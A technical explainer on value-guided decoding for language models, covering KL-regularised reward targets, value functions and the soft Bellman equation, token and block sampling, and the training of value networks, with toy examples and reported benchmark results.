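# Value-guided decoding: sampling a language model reweighted by value estimates, and what the sampling process converges to

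## Sampling a language model reweighted by a reward

Value-guided decoding is a family of methods for steering a language model's output without changing its weights. At each step, a separate function scores the unfinished text by how well it is likely to turn out, and the sampler multiplies the model's probabilities by that score. The aim is to sample finished texts from the original model's distribution, reweighted by a reward. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) call this problem test-time alignment in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*.

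A language model takes a prompt and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To write a response, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, runs the model again on the longer text, and carries on until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response y is therefore a product with one factor per token:

π_ref(y) = π_ref(y₁) × π_ref(y₂ | y₁) × π_ref(y₃ | y₁y₂) × …

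Here π_ref is the reference model, the unmodified language model, and the vertical bar means "given". The response length H is the number of steps in a complete response, where each step adds a token or a block of tokens. The formulas omit the prompt because it stays fixed.

We can check every formula by hand in a small example. Suppose the alphabet is {0,1}, responses have two tokens, and π_ref samples each token independently and uniformly. The four responses 00, 01, 10 and 11 then have probability 1/4 each. Suppose also that a rule forbids 01 and permits the rest.

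### Reward, and the penalty for leaving the reference model

A reward r(y) is a number assigned to a complete response y. It might come from a network trained to predict which of two texts people prefer, or it might be 1 for a correct answer to a math problem and 0 for a wrong one.

Maximising a language model's expected reward can leave it able to write only one response, which few people want. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if a single response has the highest reward, the distribution with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on that response. This is true even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and exploration is good.

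The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from π_ref. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. (It is not symmetric, so the order matters.) The KL-regularised objective for a sampler π is then

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π is the average over responses drawn from π and β > 0 sets the price of departing from the reference model.

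This objective has an exact maximiser:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The proof takes two lines, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has it in about this form. Take logarithms in the formula for π* and solve for the reward: r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Put that into J. The terms in π_ref cancel, and what remains is

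J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Only the last term depends on π. Its minimum is zero, reached only when π = π*, so π* is the unique maximizer and the maximum is β log Z. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, stresses that this argument needs only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative, without calculus or Lagrange multipliers. He also traces the formula through statistical physics, control theory and reinforcement learning, and remarks that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

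The same line shows how far any other sampler π falls short of π* on the objective: J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*). A sampler therefore scores higher on the objective exactly when it samples more accurately from π*, if accuracy is measured by KL(π‖π*).

In the toy case, let the three permitted responses have reward 1, let 01 have reward 0, and let β = 1. Then Z = (3e + 1)/4 ≈ 2.29, and the best attainable score is log Z ≈ 0.83. The reference model scores 0.75, since it gets the reward three times in four and has no penalty. A sampler that always writes 10 gets the full reward every time but has a penalty of log 4 ≈ 1.39, so at this β it scores −0.39, which is lower than the reference model.

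π* approaches π_ref as β grows and concentrates on the responses with the highest reward as β shrinks. Responses with equal reward keep the same relative probabilities they have under the reference model. Lowering β from 1 to 0.2 reduces the forbidden response's probability under π* from 0.11 to about 0.002.

### Conditioning on a rule

Nothing in the construction of π* depends on the exponential. Take any non-negative weight τ(y) on complete responses, which Rohatgi and colleagues call a tilt, and define the target distribution as

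π*(y) = π_ref(y) τ(y) / Z, where Z is the average of τ over responses drawn from π_ref.

With τ = exp(r/β), this distribution is the maximiser above. The other main case sets τ(y) = 1 if a response obeys some rule and 0 if it does not. Then π* is π_ref conditioned on the rule, and the normalising constant Z is the probability that a sample from π_ref obeys the rule. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise talk as before. In the toy case, Z = 3/4 and the target gives probability 1/3 each to 00, 10 and 11.

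*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) notes that if the reward is 0 or 1, the KL-regularised target becomes the conditional distribution as β goes to zero. The paper also points out that, of all distributions that never break the rule, this one is the closest to the reference model, which is a reason to want it. For any distribution q that never breaks the rule, π_ref = Z π* on every response q can produce, so KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖π*) + log(1/Z). The second term is the same for every such q (log 4/3 ≈ 0.29 in the toy case), and the first is zero only when q = π*.

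Fine-tuning changes the model's weights to bring its distribution close to π*. By the shortfall formula, this amounts to minimising KL(π‖π*). When the model cannot match the target exactly, this divergence can penalise it far more for writing responses the target excludes or makes very unlikely than for missing responses the target permits. A sampler that always writes 10 misses two of the three permitted responses, but its divergence from the toy target is only log 3 ≈ 1.10. A sampler that keeps all three in equal shares but writes 01 one time in a hundred has an infinite divergence, or about 10 if the target is the KL-regularised one with β = 0.001. Training would choose the first sampler if these were the only two options.

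*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument more generally and predicts that small β pushes trained models towards collapse whenever they can't represent the target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the expected-reward term itself, which the KL penalty can only counteract. Decoding methods avoid this difficulty because they don't need weights that represent π*, but they do have to sample from it, which is hard for a different reason.

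### Why the target cannot be read off

For a single response y, π_ref(y) and τ(y) are easy to compute, since π_ref(y) is a product of known factors and τ(y) takes one call to the reward. But π*(y) also depends on Z, which is a sum over every possible response. That sum has four terms in the toy case and about 10^470 for responses of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, which is far too many to add up. Even simple properties of a text can require a sum of this kind. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love".

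In general, no shortcut avoids the sum. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, build a model whose every next-token probability is easy to compute. The model generates m random bits, which represent true-or-false settings for the variables of a logical formula. It stops there if the settings satisfy the formula, and otherwise generates one more symbol before stopping. If we condition on the response having the shorter length, the normalising constant is the fraction of settings that satisfy the formula. Computing it exactly therefore means counting solutions, a #P-hard problem that complexity theorists believe has no efficient algorithm. Rules like this one, which concerns only length, are hard because they depend on text the model has not yet written. Conditioning on how a response begins is easy, because we can supply the required beginning and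 let the model continue.

Exact computation in the worst case is a demanding standard, and an estimate of Z is often enough. When Z = 3/4, a few hundred draws from π_ref estimate it well enough. Sampling does not require Z at all, since we can draw whole responses from π_ref until one obeys the rule. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, which is 4/3 in the toy case and ten million if the reference model obeys the rule once in ten million tries.

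Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a method that evaluates rewards only on finished responses essentially cannot avoid this many reward evaluations. Let C be a bound on the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y). C can be as large as 2^H, where H is the response length. Their construction picks a random set of rewarded strings from the 2^H binary strings of length H. The set makes up a fraction 10/C of the total, and β is such that the target π* still puts more than 90% of its probability on the set. Averaged over the random choice of set, a sampler that evaluates the reward at most C/40 times has at most a one-in-four chance of finding a rewarded string, so for some choice of the set its output must be far from π*. To do better, a sampler needs information about responses before they are finished.

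### The value of a partial response

That information is the value. For a partial response s, the value V(s) is the average tilt of the complete responses that the reference model produces when it continues from s:

V(s) = E[ τ(y) | y begins with s ], with y drawn from π_ref.

The value is Z for the empty response and τ(y) for a complete response y. The value of a partial response s is the average of the values of its one-token extensions, weighted by the reference model's next-token probabilities.

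It helps to picture the partial responses as a tree, the generation tree. Its root is the empty response, each node has one child for every token that could come next, and its leaves are the complete responses. The toy tree has seven nodes:

| Node | Probability that π_ref passes through it | Value V |
|---|---|---|
| empty response | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 00 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 0 |
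| 10 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 11 | 1/4 | 1 |

A sequence drawn from the target begins with 1 with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 under the reference model. A left-to-right sampler needs the values at nodes 0 and 1 to make that shift.

V is an average over the reference model's possible completions, whereas "value" in reinforcement learning often means the best outcome still reachable. Under that second definition, nodes 0 and 1 tie because each can still lead to a permitted response. If a search knew the best reachable outcome from every node, it could go directly to the highest reward. That information is much harder to obtain than an average, which one can estimate by sampling many completions from the model and scoring them.

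Sampling with V gives more variety than always following the highest value, and it can also earn more reward. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example, shown here with binary strings of length 20 and a uniform reference model. Strings that begin with 1 all earn 1/512. A string that begins with 0 earns 1 if its last ten tokens are all 0, and nothing otherwise. The opening 0 therefore has value 1/1024, half the value of the opening 1. Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-valued partial responses at each step, drops every string beginning with 0 by the tenth token unless it keeps more than 512 partial responses, and so earns 1/512. Sampling in proportion to π_ref times the reward produces a string beginning with 0 one time in three, and that string always earns 1. Rohatgi and colleagues add that beam search does better on other problems, but the example shows that greedily maximizing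 average future reward can fail even when the averages are exact.

### Markov chains

The constant Z is infeasible to compute, but it cancels in the ratio of two responses' probabilities: π*(y)/π*(y′) = π_ref(y)τ(y) / (π_ref(y′)τ(y′)). Markov chains can sample from a distribution using only such ratios.

A Markov chain is a random process that moves among a set of states, where the chance of the next move depends only on the current state. Write P(u→v) for the transition probability, the chance of going to v from u. A distribution μ over states is stationary if one step of the chain leaves it unchanged: draw a state from μ, make one random move, and the new state again has distribution μ. The easiest way to establish this is to check detailed balance,

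μ(u) P(u→v) = μ(v) P(v→u) for every pair of states,

which means that in the long run as much probability flows from u to v as back. Summing over u gives μ(v) on the right, since the chain must go somewhere from v, and on the left the probability of being at v after one step. So μ is stationary.

On a finite set of states, the chain has a single stationary distribution and converges to it from any start if it can get from every state to every other and does not cycle through them with a fixed period. The usual measure of how close it has come is total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It also equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each state. The toy π_ref and its target are 1/4 apart, and the event on which they differ most is the response 01. The mixing time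 is the number of steps the chain needs, from the worst starting state, to bring its distance from the stationary distribution below a chosen threshold, often 1/4.

The following chain on the states 00, 10 and 11 has the toy target as its stationary distribution. Each step picks one of the two positions at random and flips the token there, unless that would produce 01, in which case the chain stays where it is. Moves between 00 and 10 have probability 1/2 in both directions, and so do moves between 10 and 11, so detailed balance holds for the distribution with probability 1/3 on each state. A chain started at 00 is at distance 2/3 from the target, and the distance halves with every step, to 1/3, 1/6 and 1/12 after the first three. From the other two starts the distance is also above 1/4 after one step and below it after two, so the mixing time for a threshold of 1/4 is 2.

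This chain moves only between complete responses and does not use values. The backtracking walk moves among all seven nodes of the tree by adding a token or deleting the last one, and it uses estimates of V to set its transition probabilities.

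## Reweighting each next token by the value of the partial response

With exact values, a sampler never has to delete a token. It can write a response from left to right, and the result is an exact sample from the target distribution π*. This works because the target's next-token probabilities have a simple form. Write sa for the partial response s followed by the token a. Wherever V(s) is positive,

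π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × V(sa) / V(s).

The proof starts from the probability that a sample from π* begins with s. This is the sum of π_ref(y)τ(y)/Z over all complete responses y that begin with s. Each π_ref(y) equals π_ref(s), the probability of writing s, times the probability of continuing from s to y. If we take π_ref(s)/Z out of the sum, what remains is the average tilt of the completions of s, which is V(s) by definition. So

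π*(s) = π_ref(s) V(s) / Z.

The same formula holds for sa. Dividing one by the other cancels Z and gives the identity.

Next-token reweighting applies this directly: at each step, multiply every next-token probability by the value of the extended response, rescale, and draw. The rescaling constant is V(s), a sum over the vocabulary, whereas Z is a sum over all possible responses. (The hard sum has not disappeared. The value of the empty response is Z, so whoever supplies exact values has already computed it.)

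In the toy case, V(0) = 1/2, V(1) = 1 and the empty response has value 3/4. The first token is therefore 0 with probability 1/2 × (1/2)/(3/4) = 1/3. After 0, the second token is always 0, because the continuation 01 has value 0. After 1, both continuations have value 1, so the second token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, as in the reference model. Hence 00, 10 and 11 each have probability 1/3, as they should.

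When the tilt takes only the values 0 and 1, the identity is Bayes' theorem, since V(s) is then the probability that a response beginning with s obeys the rule. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) used this to steer a model towards an attribute such as formality. The method needs only the model's output scores and a predictor of the attribute that works on unfinished text.

The predictor has to give a probability, because a yes-or-no check of whether some permitted completion exists would keep the sampler from ever breaking the rule but would produce the wrong distribution. In the toy case, both first tokens pass such a check, so the sampler starts with 0 half the time and writes 00 with probability 1/2. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li et al., 2025) proves this for random bit strings that must contain at least one 0, where the string 11…10 comes out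 twice as often as any other. That error is negligible for long strings because it affects only one of very many strings, but other rules make it large. For example, if a 20-bit string starting with 0 must be all zeros, while one starting with 1 may continue freely, the all-zero string comes out half the time, although its target probability is one in 524,289.

### The soft Bellman equation

When the tilt comes from a reward, τ = exp(r/β), it is convenient to put the values on the same scale as the reward by defining Q(s) = β log V(s). For a complete response, Q(y) = r(y). Since V(s) is the average of V(sa) over the reference model's next tokens,

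Q(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(sa)/β),

and the identity becomes

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp( (Q(sa) − Q(s)) / β ).

The equation for Q(s) is the soft Bellman equation. An ordinary Bellman equation, the basic recursion of reinforcement learning, sets the value of a state to the best value reachable by one more action. The KL penalty smooths that maximum in the soft version. If we treat Q(sa) as the reward for writing a after s, then choosing the next-token distribution p to maximise the average of Q(sa) minus β KL(p‖π_ref(·|s)) is the KL-regularised objective again, with one token in place of a whole response. Its maximum is Q(s) and its maximiser is π*(·|s). Q(s) is therefore the best score attainable from s, where the score is the final reward minus the penalties on all remaining tokens. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the same interpretation and traces the equations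 to Geist and colleagues in 2019 and to the soft Q-learning of Haarnoja and colleagues in 2017.

The parameter β sets how much weight Q gives to high-reward completions, with smaller β giving them more. In the toy example, half the completions of 0 have reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. For very large β, Q(0) is close to the average reward of 1/2. It is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.86 at β = 0.2, and it approaches 1, the best reachable reward, as β goes to zero. In that limit, the soft equation becomes ordinary dynamic programming over the tokens that the reference model can generate.

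The differences Q(sa) − Q(s) also divide a response's reward among its tokens. Their sum along a response telescopes to r(y) − β log Z. At β = 1, the response 00 gets −0.21 for its first token and +0.38 for its second, while 10 gets +0.17 for its first and 0 for its second. Both sum to 0.17 because both responses earn the same reward. Each difference divided by β is the log of the ratio between the target's and the reference model's probability for that token. Log-ratios between two models' token probabilities can therefore be treated as credit if one model is the KL-regularised optimum relative to the other. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) warns against treating them as credit for arbitrary pairs of models. A model that merely reads some additional text before scoring the response need not be such an optimum.

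### Enumeration and rejection

If the vocabulary is small, the sampler can compute π_ref(a|s)V(sa) for every token and draw one in proportion to these products. A response of H tokens then takes H value evaluations for each token in the vocabulary. The reference model gives all the next-token probabilities in one pass, but a value function may have to score each extended text separately. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token response would then take five million evaluations. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) reduces this number by scoring only the k most probable tokens. The sampler can then never choose any other token, even one that the reward strongly favours.

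Rejection sampling avoids the enumeration without that bias. Let M be at least as large as V(sa)/V(s) for every token a. Draw a from the reference model, accept it with probability V(sa)/(M V(s)), and otherwise draw again. One attempt ends with the acceptance of a with probability

π_ref(a | s) × V(sa) / (M V(s)) = π*(a | s) / M,

so accepted tokens have exactly the right distribution and the sampler needs M attempts on average.

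This version requires V(s) to equal the average of the values one token later, which estimated values generally do not. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) introduced a procedure that estimates this average from samples, and Rohatgi and colleagues use a slight variant. It draws 4M log(4/δ) tokens and uses the mean of their values as the normaliser, then tries up to that many times to accept a new token. If every attempt fails, it returns a plain draw from the reference model. The result is within total variation distance δ of the right distribution, provided M is at least four times the largest ratio between the two distributions' token probabilities.

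### How much the values save

Drawing whole responses until one is accepted needs no values. For a general tilt, the sampler accepts y with probability proportional to τ(y). Two coverage coefficients determine the costs of the two methods:

C_whole = max over y of π*(y)/π_ref(y), which equals the largest tilt divided by Z,

C_step = max over s and a of π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s), which equals the largest V(sa)/V(s).

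Sampling whole responses takes C_whole responses on average, or H × C_whole tokens. Next-token reweighting with exact values takes at most H × C_step tokens, apart from a logarithmic factor if it has to estimate the normaliser.

The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its H steps, so it can grow exponentially with H. For example, if the reference model writes uniformly random bits and the rule permits only the all-zero string, the reference model writes 0 with probability 1/2 at each step and the target writes it with probability 1, so C_step is 2 and C_whole is 2^H. Botta and colleagues use this case to compare the expected number of model calls, which is H × 2^H when sampling whole responses and 2H when sampling token by token. At H = 20, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

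Much milder rules have the same effect on long responses. If each token independently has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, only about one in 23,000 responses of 1,000 tokens follows it. Getting one such response therefore takes about 23 million sampled tokens, compared with about 1,010 when the sampler uses values.

In the toy case C_step exceeds C_whole, although Rohatgi and colleagues also state that it never does. C_whole is 4/3, but after an opening 0 the target requires a second 0, which the reference model generates with probability 1/2, so C_step is 2. A similar bound holds on average if the sampler uses the smallest valid M at each partial response s, namely the largest V(sa)/V(s). The sampler reaches s with probability π_ref(s)V(s)/Z. Multiplying this by M cancels V(s), so the expected number of attempts at a given step is the average of max_a V(sa)/Z over partial responses drawn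 from π_ref. No value exceeds the largest tilt, so this average is at most C_whole. Partial responses from which the reference model usually goes wrong take many attempts to continue, but the sampler seldom reaches them. In the toy case both methods average 8/3 tokens per response.

Values help less when the difficulty is in a single step. If the target needs one token that the reference model writes once in a million times, C_step is at least a million, and rejection sampling must keep drawing until that token appears. Enumeration would find it at once, since the computation it needs does not depend on coverage.

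Sampling also requires a minimum number of value queries. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026) point out in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* that, for binary tokens, H queries are enough when the values are exact, and that some multiple of H is unavoidable because the target distribution may put all its probability on a single unknown string. They prove that nearly H² queries are needed when the values are accurate only up to a constant factor.

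### Generating without values

The earlier lower bound shows that any sampler given rewards only for finished responses, not just whole-response rejection, can need exponentially many evaluations. To complete the proof, Rohatgi and colleagues compare the problem with the random set of rewarded strings to one in which no string earns anything and the target is π_ref itself. A sampler that finds no rewarded string behaves the same on both problems, so for some choice of the set its output distributions on the two are at most 1/4 apart. If each were also within 1/4 of its target, the targets would be at most 3/4 apart. But one target puts at least 90% of its probability on the rewarded set and the other at most 10%, so the targets are at least 0.8 apart. A similar argument shows that a sampler needs on the order of C evaluations to come within 1/(8 log C) of the best KL-regularised score at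 β = 1/log C on every problem with C_whole at most C.

Foster and colleagues prove a related bound for learning, where an algorithm draws responses from the model, requests reward labels for some of them, and tries to find a near-optimal sampler. The algorithm must draw at least on the order of C_whole or exp(R_max/β) responses, whichever is smaller, where R_max is the largest possible reward. It can need far fewer reward labels, so it may have all the labels it needs and still have to draw an exponential number of responses. If Q is also a linear function of known features, they show that exploring token by token replaces whole-response coverage with single-step coverage.

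Even generating one permitted response can be infeasible without guidance. This task is easier than sampling from π*, since the relative probabilities of the permitted responses no longer matter. Botta and colleagues show two ways it can still be hard. In their first construction, the rule permits only strings of H bits with an even number of ones. The model generates H − 1 fair random bits and then a last bit that makes the total odd, except after one secret sequence, where it makes the total even. Exactly one string is therefore both permitted and possible under the model. Querying the model on a wrong sequence rules out only that sequence, so the search takes an exponential number of queries. With values it takes H steps, because V is positive only on the path to that string.

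In the second construction, the model writes uniform random bits, and nothing about it is secret. Each bit determines whether one of H given whole numbers is included, and the included numbers must add up to a given total. Finding a string that meets this requirement is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, although checking a given string is easy. Computing exact values must also be hard here, because next-token reweighting could use them to solve the problem quickly.

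In practice, a trained network has to replace the exact check, and Botta and colleagues combined one with simple backtracking. When the network rejects the text so far, the sampler deletes the last few tokens and refills those positions with the model's most probable tokens, up to a fixed number of times. They first tested this on a small transformer trained to write balanced brackets. Ordinary sampling gave a correct completion 33% of the time from unfinished strings where the model had previously made an error. Allowing up to four deletions of six tokens each raised this to 92%. Allowing up to four deletions of four tokens each cut the errors from 462 to 200 on 10,000 new prompts with an unusual mix of brackets.

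The evidence from real code is weaker. When CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter language model, wrote test cases for a Python function, backtracking raised the share of distinct correct tests from 0.660 to 0.714. The baseline's standard error was 0.042, so the difference could be noise. Replacing the network's scores with random numbers gave 0.663, which suggests that any gain came from the scores and not from the deletions alone. The method does not sample from π*, because the refilling step always takes the most probable token.

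### Blocks of tokens

A step can also be a block of tokens, such as a line of code. There are too many possible blocks to enumerate, so practical methods draw K candidate blocks from the reference model and estimate the value of the response with each block added. Blockwise best-of-K keeps the candidate with the highest value. Block rejection sampling, as Rohatgi and colleagues call it, picks one of the K candidates with probability proportional to its value.

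Block rejection sampling approaches π* as K grows, while best-of-K moves away from it. In the toy case with one-token blocks and K = 2, sampling in proportion to value picks 0 as the first token with probability 5/12, halfway between the reference model's 1/2 and the target's 1/3. Best-of-2 picks 0 only if both candidates are 0, which has probability 1/4. With best-of-10, that probability is below one in a thousand, and the response 00 almost never appears. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), which describes both tokenwise sampling and blockwise best-of-K, notes that the blockwise method is not designed to solve the KL-regularised objective optimally.

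Best-of-K loses 00 because it chooses too early. If a block is as long as the response, best-of-K draws K complete responses and keeps the best one. For a reward of 0 or 1 with ties broken at random, this is rejection sampling limited to K attempts, and any permitted response it returns follows the target distribution.

Shorter blocks can still yield more reward for the same number of tokens. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compares methods on 1,024 dialogue prompts with 256-token responses, measured by the lowest of several rewards. Choosing among 4 candidates every 16 tokens beat choosing once among 16 complete responses and used a quarter as many sampled tokens. Longer blocks need fewer value evaluations, but the largest ratio between target and reference probability for a block can grow exponentially with its length, as it does for whole responses.

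### Beam search with exact values

Beam search did worse than sampling in the earlier example, where the value was the average reward. Using Q as the value instead does better when β is small enough, because Q gives more weight to high rewards.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that β may have to be very small. In a variant of the earlier example, strings still have 20 random bits, and those that begin with 0 and end in ten zeros still get the full reward of 1, but every string that begins with 1 now gets 1/2. With β = 1/(18 log 2), about 0.08, the tilt is 2^18 for a reward of 1 and 512 for a reward of 1/2. A string that begins with 0 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of the full reward, so the value of an opening 0 is about 257, compared with 512 for an opening 1. At the same widths as before, beam search discards every string beginning with 0 and ends with a reward of 1/2. A sample from π* begins with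 0 a third of the time and then almost always gets a reward of 1, so the average reward is about 0.67.

If we halve β, the order reverses. An opening 0 now has value 2^26, and an opening 1 has value 2^18. Even a search that keeps a single partial response finds a string with reward 1 every time. Sampling from π* gives an average reward of 0.998.

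## How value estimates are learned, and what guided decoding achieves with them

Next-token reweighting is exact when the values are exact, but for most rewards nobody can compute the exact values. Practical systems use an estimate V̂, usually the output of a neural network, and what the network estimates depends on its training labels. Some training methods estimate the average tilt, which is V in the formulas above. Others estimate the average reward, which would give the wrong distribution even if the network fitted its labels perfectly.

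### Labels from finished texts

Yang and Klein trained FUDGE's predictor, a classifier, on complete texts drawn from the language model. They labeled each text 1 if it had the desired attribute and 0 if not, then cut it at every position and gave each partial text the same label. The classifier learned to predict this label from the partial text.

A single label is a poor estimate of a partial text's value, but the average of the labels is right. In the toy case, half the samples that begin with 0 end as 00 and get the label 1, and the other half end as 01 and get the label 0. The average label, 1/2, equals V(0), and it is the prediction that minimises both the squared error and the cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers). When the tilt is 0 or 1, training with either loss therefore targets the average tilt, provided the texts come from π_ref.

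In Yang and Klein's main test, the model had to write the second line of a couplet in iambic pentameter, rhyme it with the first line and end the sentence there. The first lines came from Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Yang and Klein trained separate predictors for meter, rhyme and sentence ending on 10 million samples from GPT-2 Medium, and multiplied the three probabilities, treating the requirements as independent. The resulting lines met all three requirements 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for the unmodified one. Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic check 45% of the time. The scores are now outdated, but later methods still use this way of labelling.

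### Average reward is not average tilt

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* handles numerical rewards by using the reward itself as the label. The network then estimates R(s), the average reward of the reference model's completions of s, and the sampler multiplies each next-token probability by exp(R(sa)/β).

This rule would be optimal if the sampler could steer only one token and the reference model then finished the response. But the sampler will steer the later tokens too, so a partial response with a few excellent completions is worth more than its average reward.

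*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two branches. Every response on the left branch has reward 0.1. On the right branch, the reference model gets reward 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, so the average reward is 0.05. If the reference model takes each branch half the time and β = 0.1, the average tilt, meaning the average of exp(reward/β), is about 2.7 on the left and 1,102 on the right. π* therefore goes right 99.8% of the time and nearly always gets reward 1. A sampler guided by average reward instead weights each branch by exp(average reward/β), which is 2.7 on the left and 1.6 on the right, so it goes left 62% of the time. Lowering β makes this worse. At β = 0.01, the sampler goes left 99% of the time and gets an average reward of about 0.11.

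Zhou and colleagues add that guidance by average reward can also lead the sampler further from the reference model. As β goes to zero, the sampler always goes left, which gives a KL divergence of log(1/p_L), where p_L and p_R are the reference model's probabilities of going left and right. They give the divergence for going right as log(1/p_R), but this omits the second choice, where the reference model picks the rewarded response one time in 20. The full divergence is log(20/p_R), so guidance by average reward does worse on both reward and divergence only if p_L is below p_R/20.

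For rewards of 0 or 1, the average reward is the probability of success p(s), and the average tilt follows from it exactly:

V(s) = 1 + p(s) (exp(1/β) − 1).

Both methods can therefore use the same trained classifier, and they differ only in the formula applied to its output. At β = 0.1, raising the success probability from 0.1% to 1% multiplies V by 9.6 but exp(R/β) by only 1.09. Raising it from 10% to 90% multiplies V by 9 and exp(R/β) by about 3,000. Guidance by average reward is therefore too weak where success is rare and much too strong where a single token changes likely failure into likely success.

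### Bellman labels and reward distributions

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* describes a second way to estimate average reward, called CD-Q. Only complete responses get their actual reward as a label. The label for a partial response s is the average of the network's current predictions for its one-token extensions sa, weighted by the reference model's next-token probabilities. Over many updates, information about rewards moves from the ends of responses towards their beginnings. The training texts can come from any model, because the reference model's probabilities are used to compute the labels.

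CD-Q averages over next tokens and does not take a maximum, despite the Q in its name. A maximum would make the network estimate the best reachable reward, which none of the methods in this section estimates. The same recursion with tilts in place of rewards would give V. The labels in this recursion come from a network that is still changing, which Zhou and colleagues note makes training with deep networks notoriously unstable.

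The 2023 experiments were more encouraging on an easy reward than on harder ones. With response length as the reward, choosing among 6 candidate blocks at a time with CD-Q gave about the same length and KL divergence as choosing among 50 complete responses. When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, or summary quality, guided decoding did not match best-of-K on whole responses. The value networks had lost some of the reward model's information. Their accuracy in predicting which of two finished responses people preferred was 63%, compared with 71% for the reward model.

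Q♯ returns to labels from finished responses and uses them to learn the whole distribution of rewards that the reference model gets from s. For right-or-wrong problems this is a single probability. For graded rewards it is a histogram. The sampler can then compute the average tilt for any β without retraining. Regression on exp(r/β) has the same target, but at β = 0.1 a correct answer would have the label 22,026 and a wrong one the label 1, so a squared-error fit would depend almost entirely on the successes. (Particle methods, which keep many partial responses and resample them, often learn the same function under the name "twist".)

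Q♯ also changes which partial responses the network is trained on. A guided sampler produces texts that the reference model rarely writes, and a network trained only on the reference model's samples may be inaccurate on them. Zhou and colleagues therefore have the guided sampler write each training response up to a random point and the reference model finish it. The label is still correct because V(s) depends only on how the reference model continues from s. They then retrain the network and repeat the process.

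They tested this with β = 0.1 and a value network of 1 billion parameters guiding Llama models of 8 billion. GSM8K is a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and MATH consists of harder competition problems. "Average reward" below is their version of Controlled Decoding:

| Problems and model | Accuracy: unguided | Accuracy: average reward | Accuracy: Q♯ | KL: average reward | KL: Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
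| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.7 |

The accuracy gains over average reward are small, and one percentage point is only five of the 500 MATH problems. The difference in KL divergence is much clearer, and the formulas predict it. The same small network also raised the MATH accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 60.6% to 63.1%.

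On a planning task, both kinds of guidance did far better than fine-tuning. The model had to write the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. Ordinary training taught it to pick the first step at random and follow that arm to its end. Q♯ and average-reward guidance both reached near-perfect accuracy on new graphs, while the reinforcement learning and preference-tuning methods that Zhou and colleagues tried never did better than random guessing.

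### Noise in the labels

A single completion gives little information about the probability of success, V, so some methods draw N completions from each partial response and use the fraction that succeed as the label. The variance of this label is V(1 − V)/N. With N = 8, the standard deviation is 0.18 at V = 1/2, about a third of the value. At V = 0.05 it is 0.08, one and a half times the value, and all eight completions fail two times in three, giving a label of zero. Next-token probabilities depend on ratios of values, so the noise causes more trouble when values are low. A network can average out much of this noise only if it sees enough similar texts.

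*Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the variance of value labels by reusing completions that have already been generated. In a worked solution, the next step has its own label from its own eight completions. Since V(s) is the average value one step later, the next step's label is also an unbiased estimate of V(s), and a weighted average of the two labels can have lower variance than either. Averaging them halves the variance if the next step leaves the chance of success unchanged, but the next step's label adds little if that step decides whether the solution succeeds. In the paper's simulation, eight completions with this correction worked about as well as ten without it.

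They labelled 180,000 solutions in this way and trained two value networks to rank finished answers to 500 MATH problems. When picking the best of 32 answers, one network's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 25.8%, while the other's stayed at 29.0%. In beam search, the gains were 0.8 and 1.4 points. They did not test next-token reweighting.

Sun and colleagues estimate each label's variance from the label itself, so when all eight completions fail, the estimated variance is zero and the correction leaves the label at zero. The weights depend on the same random completions as the labels, so the combined label is no longer exactly unbiased.

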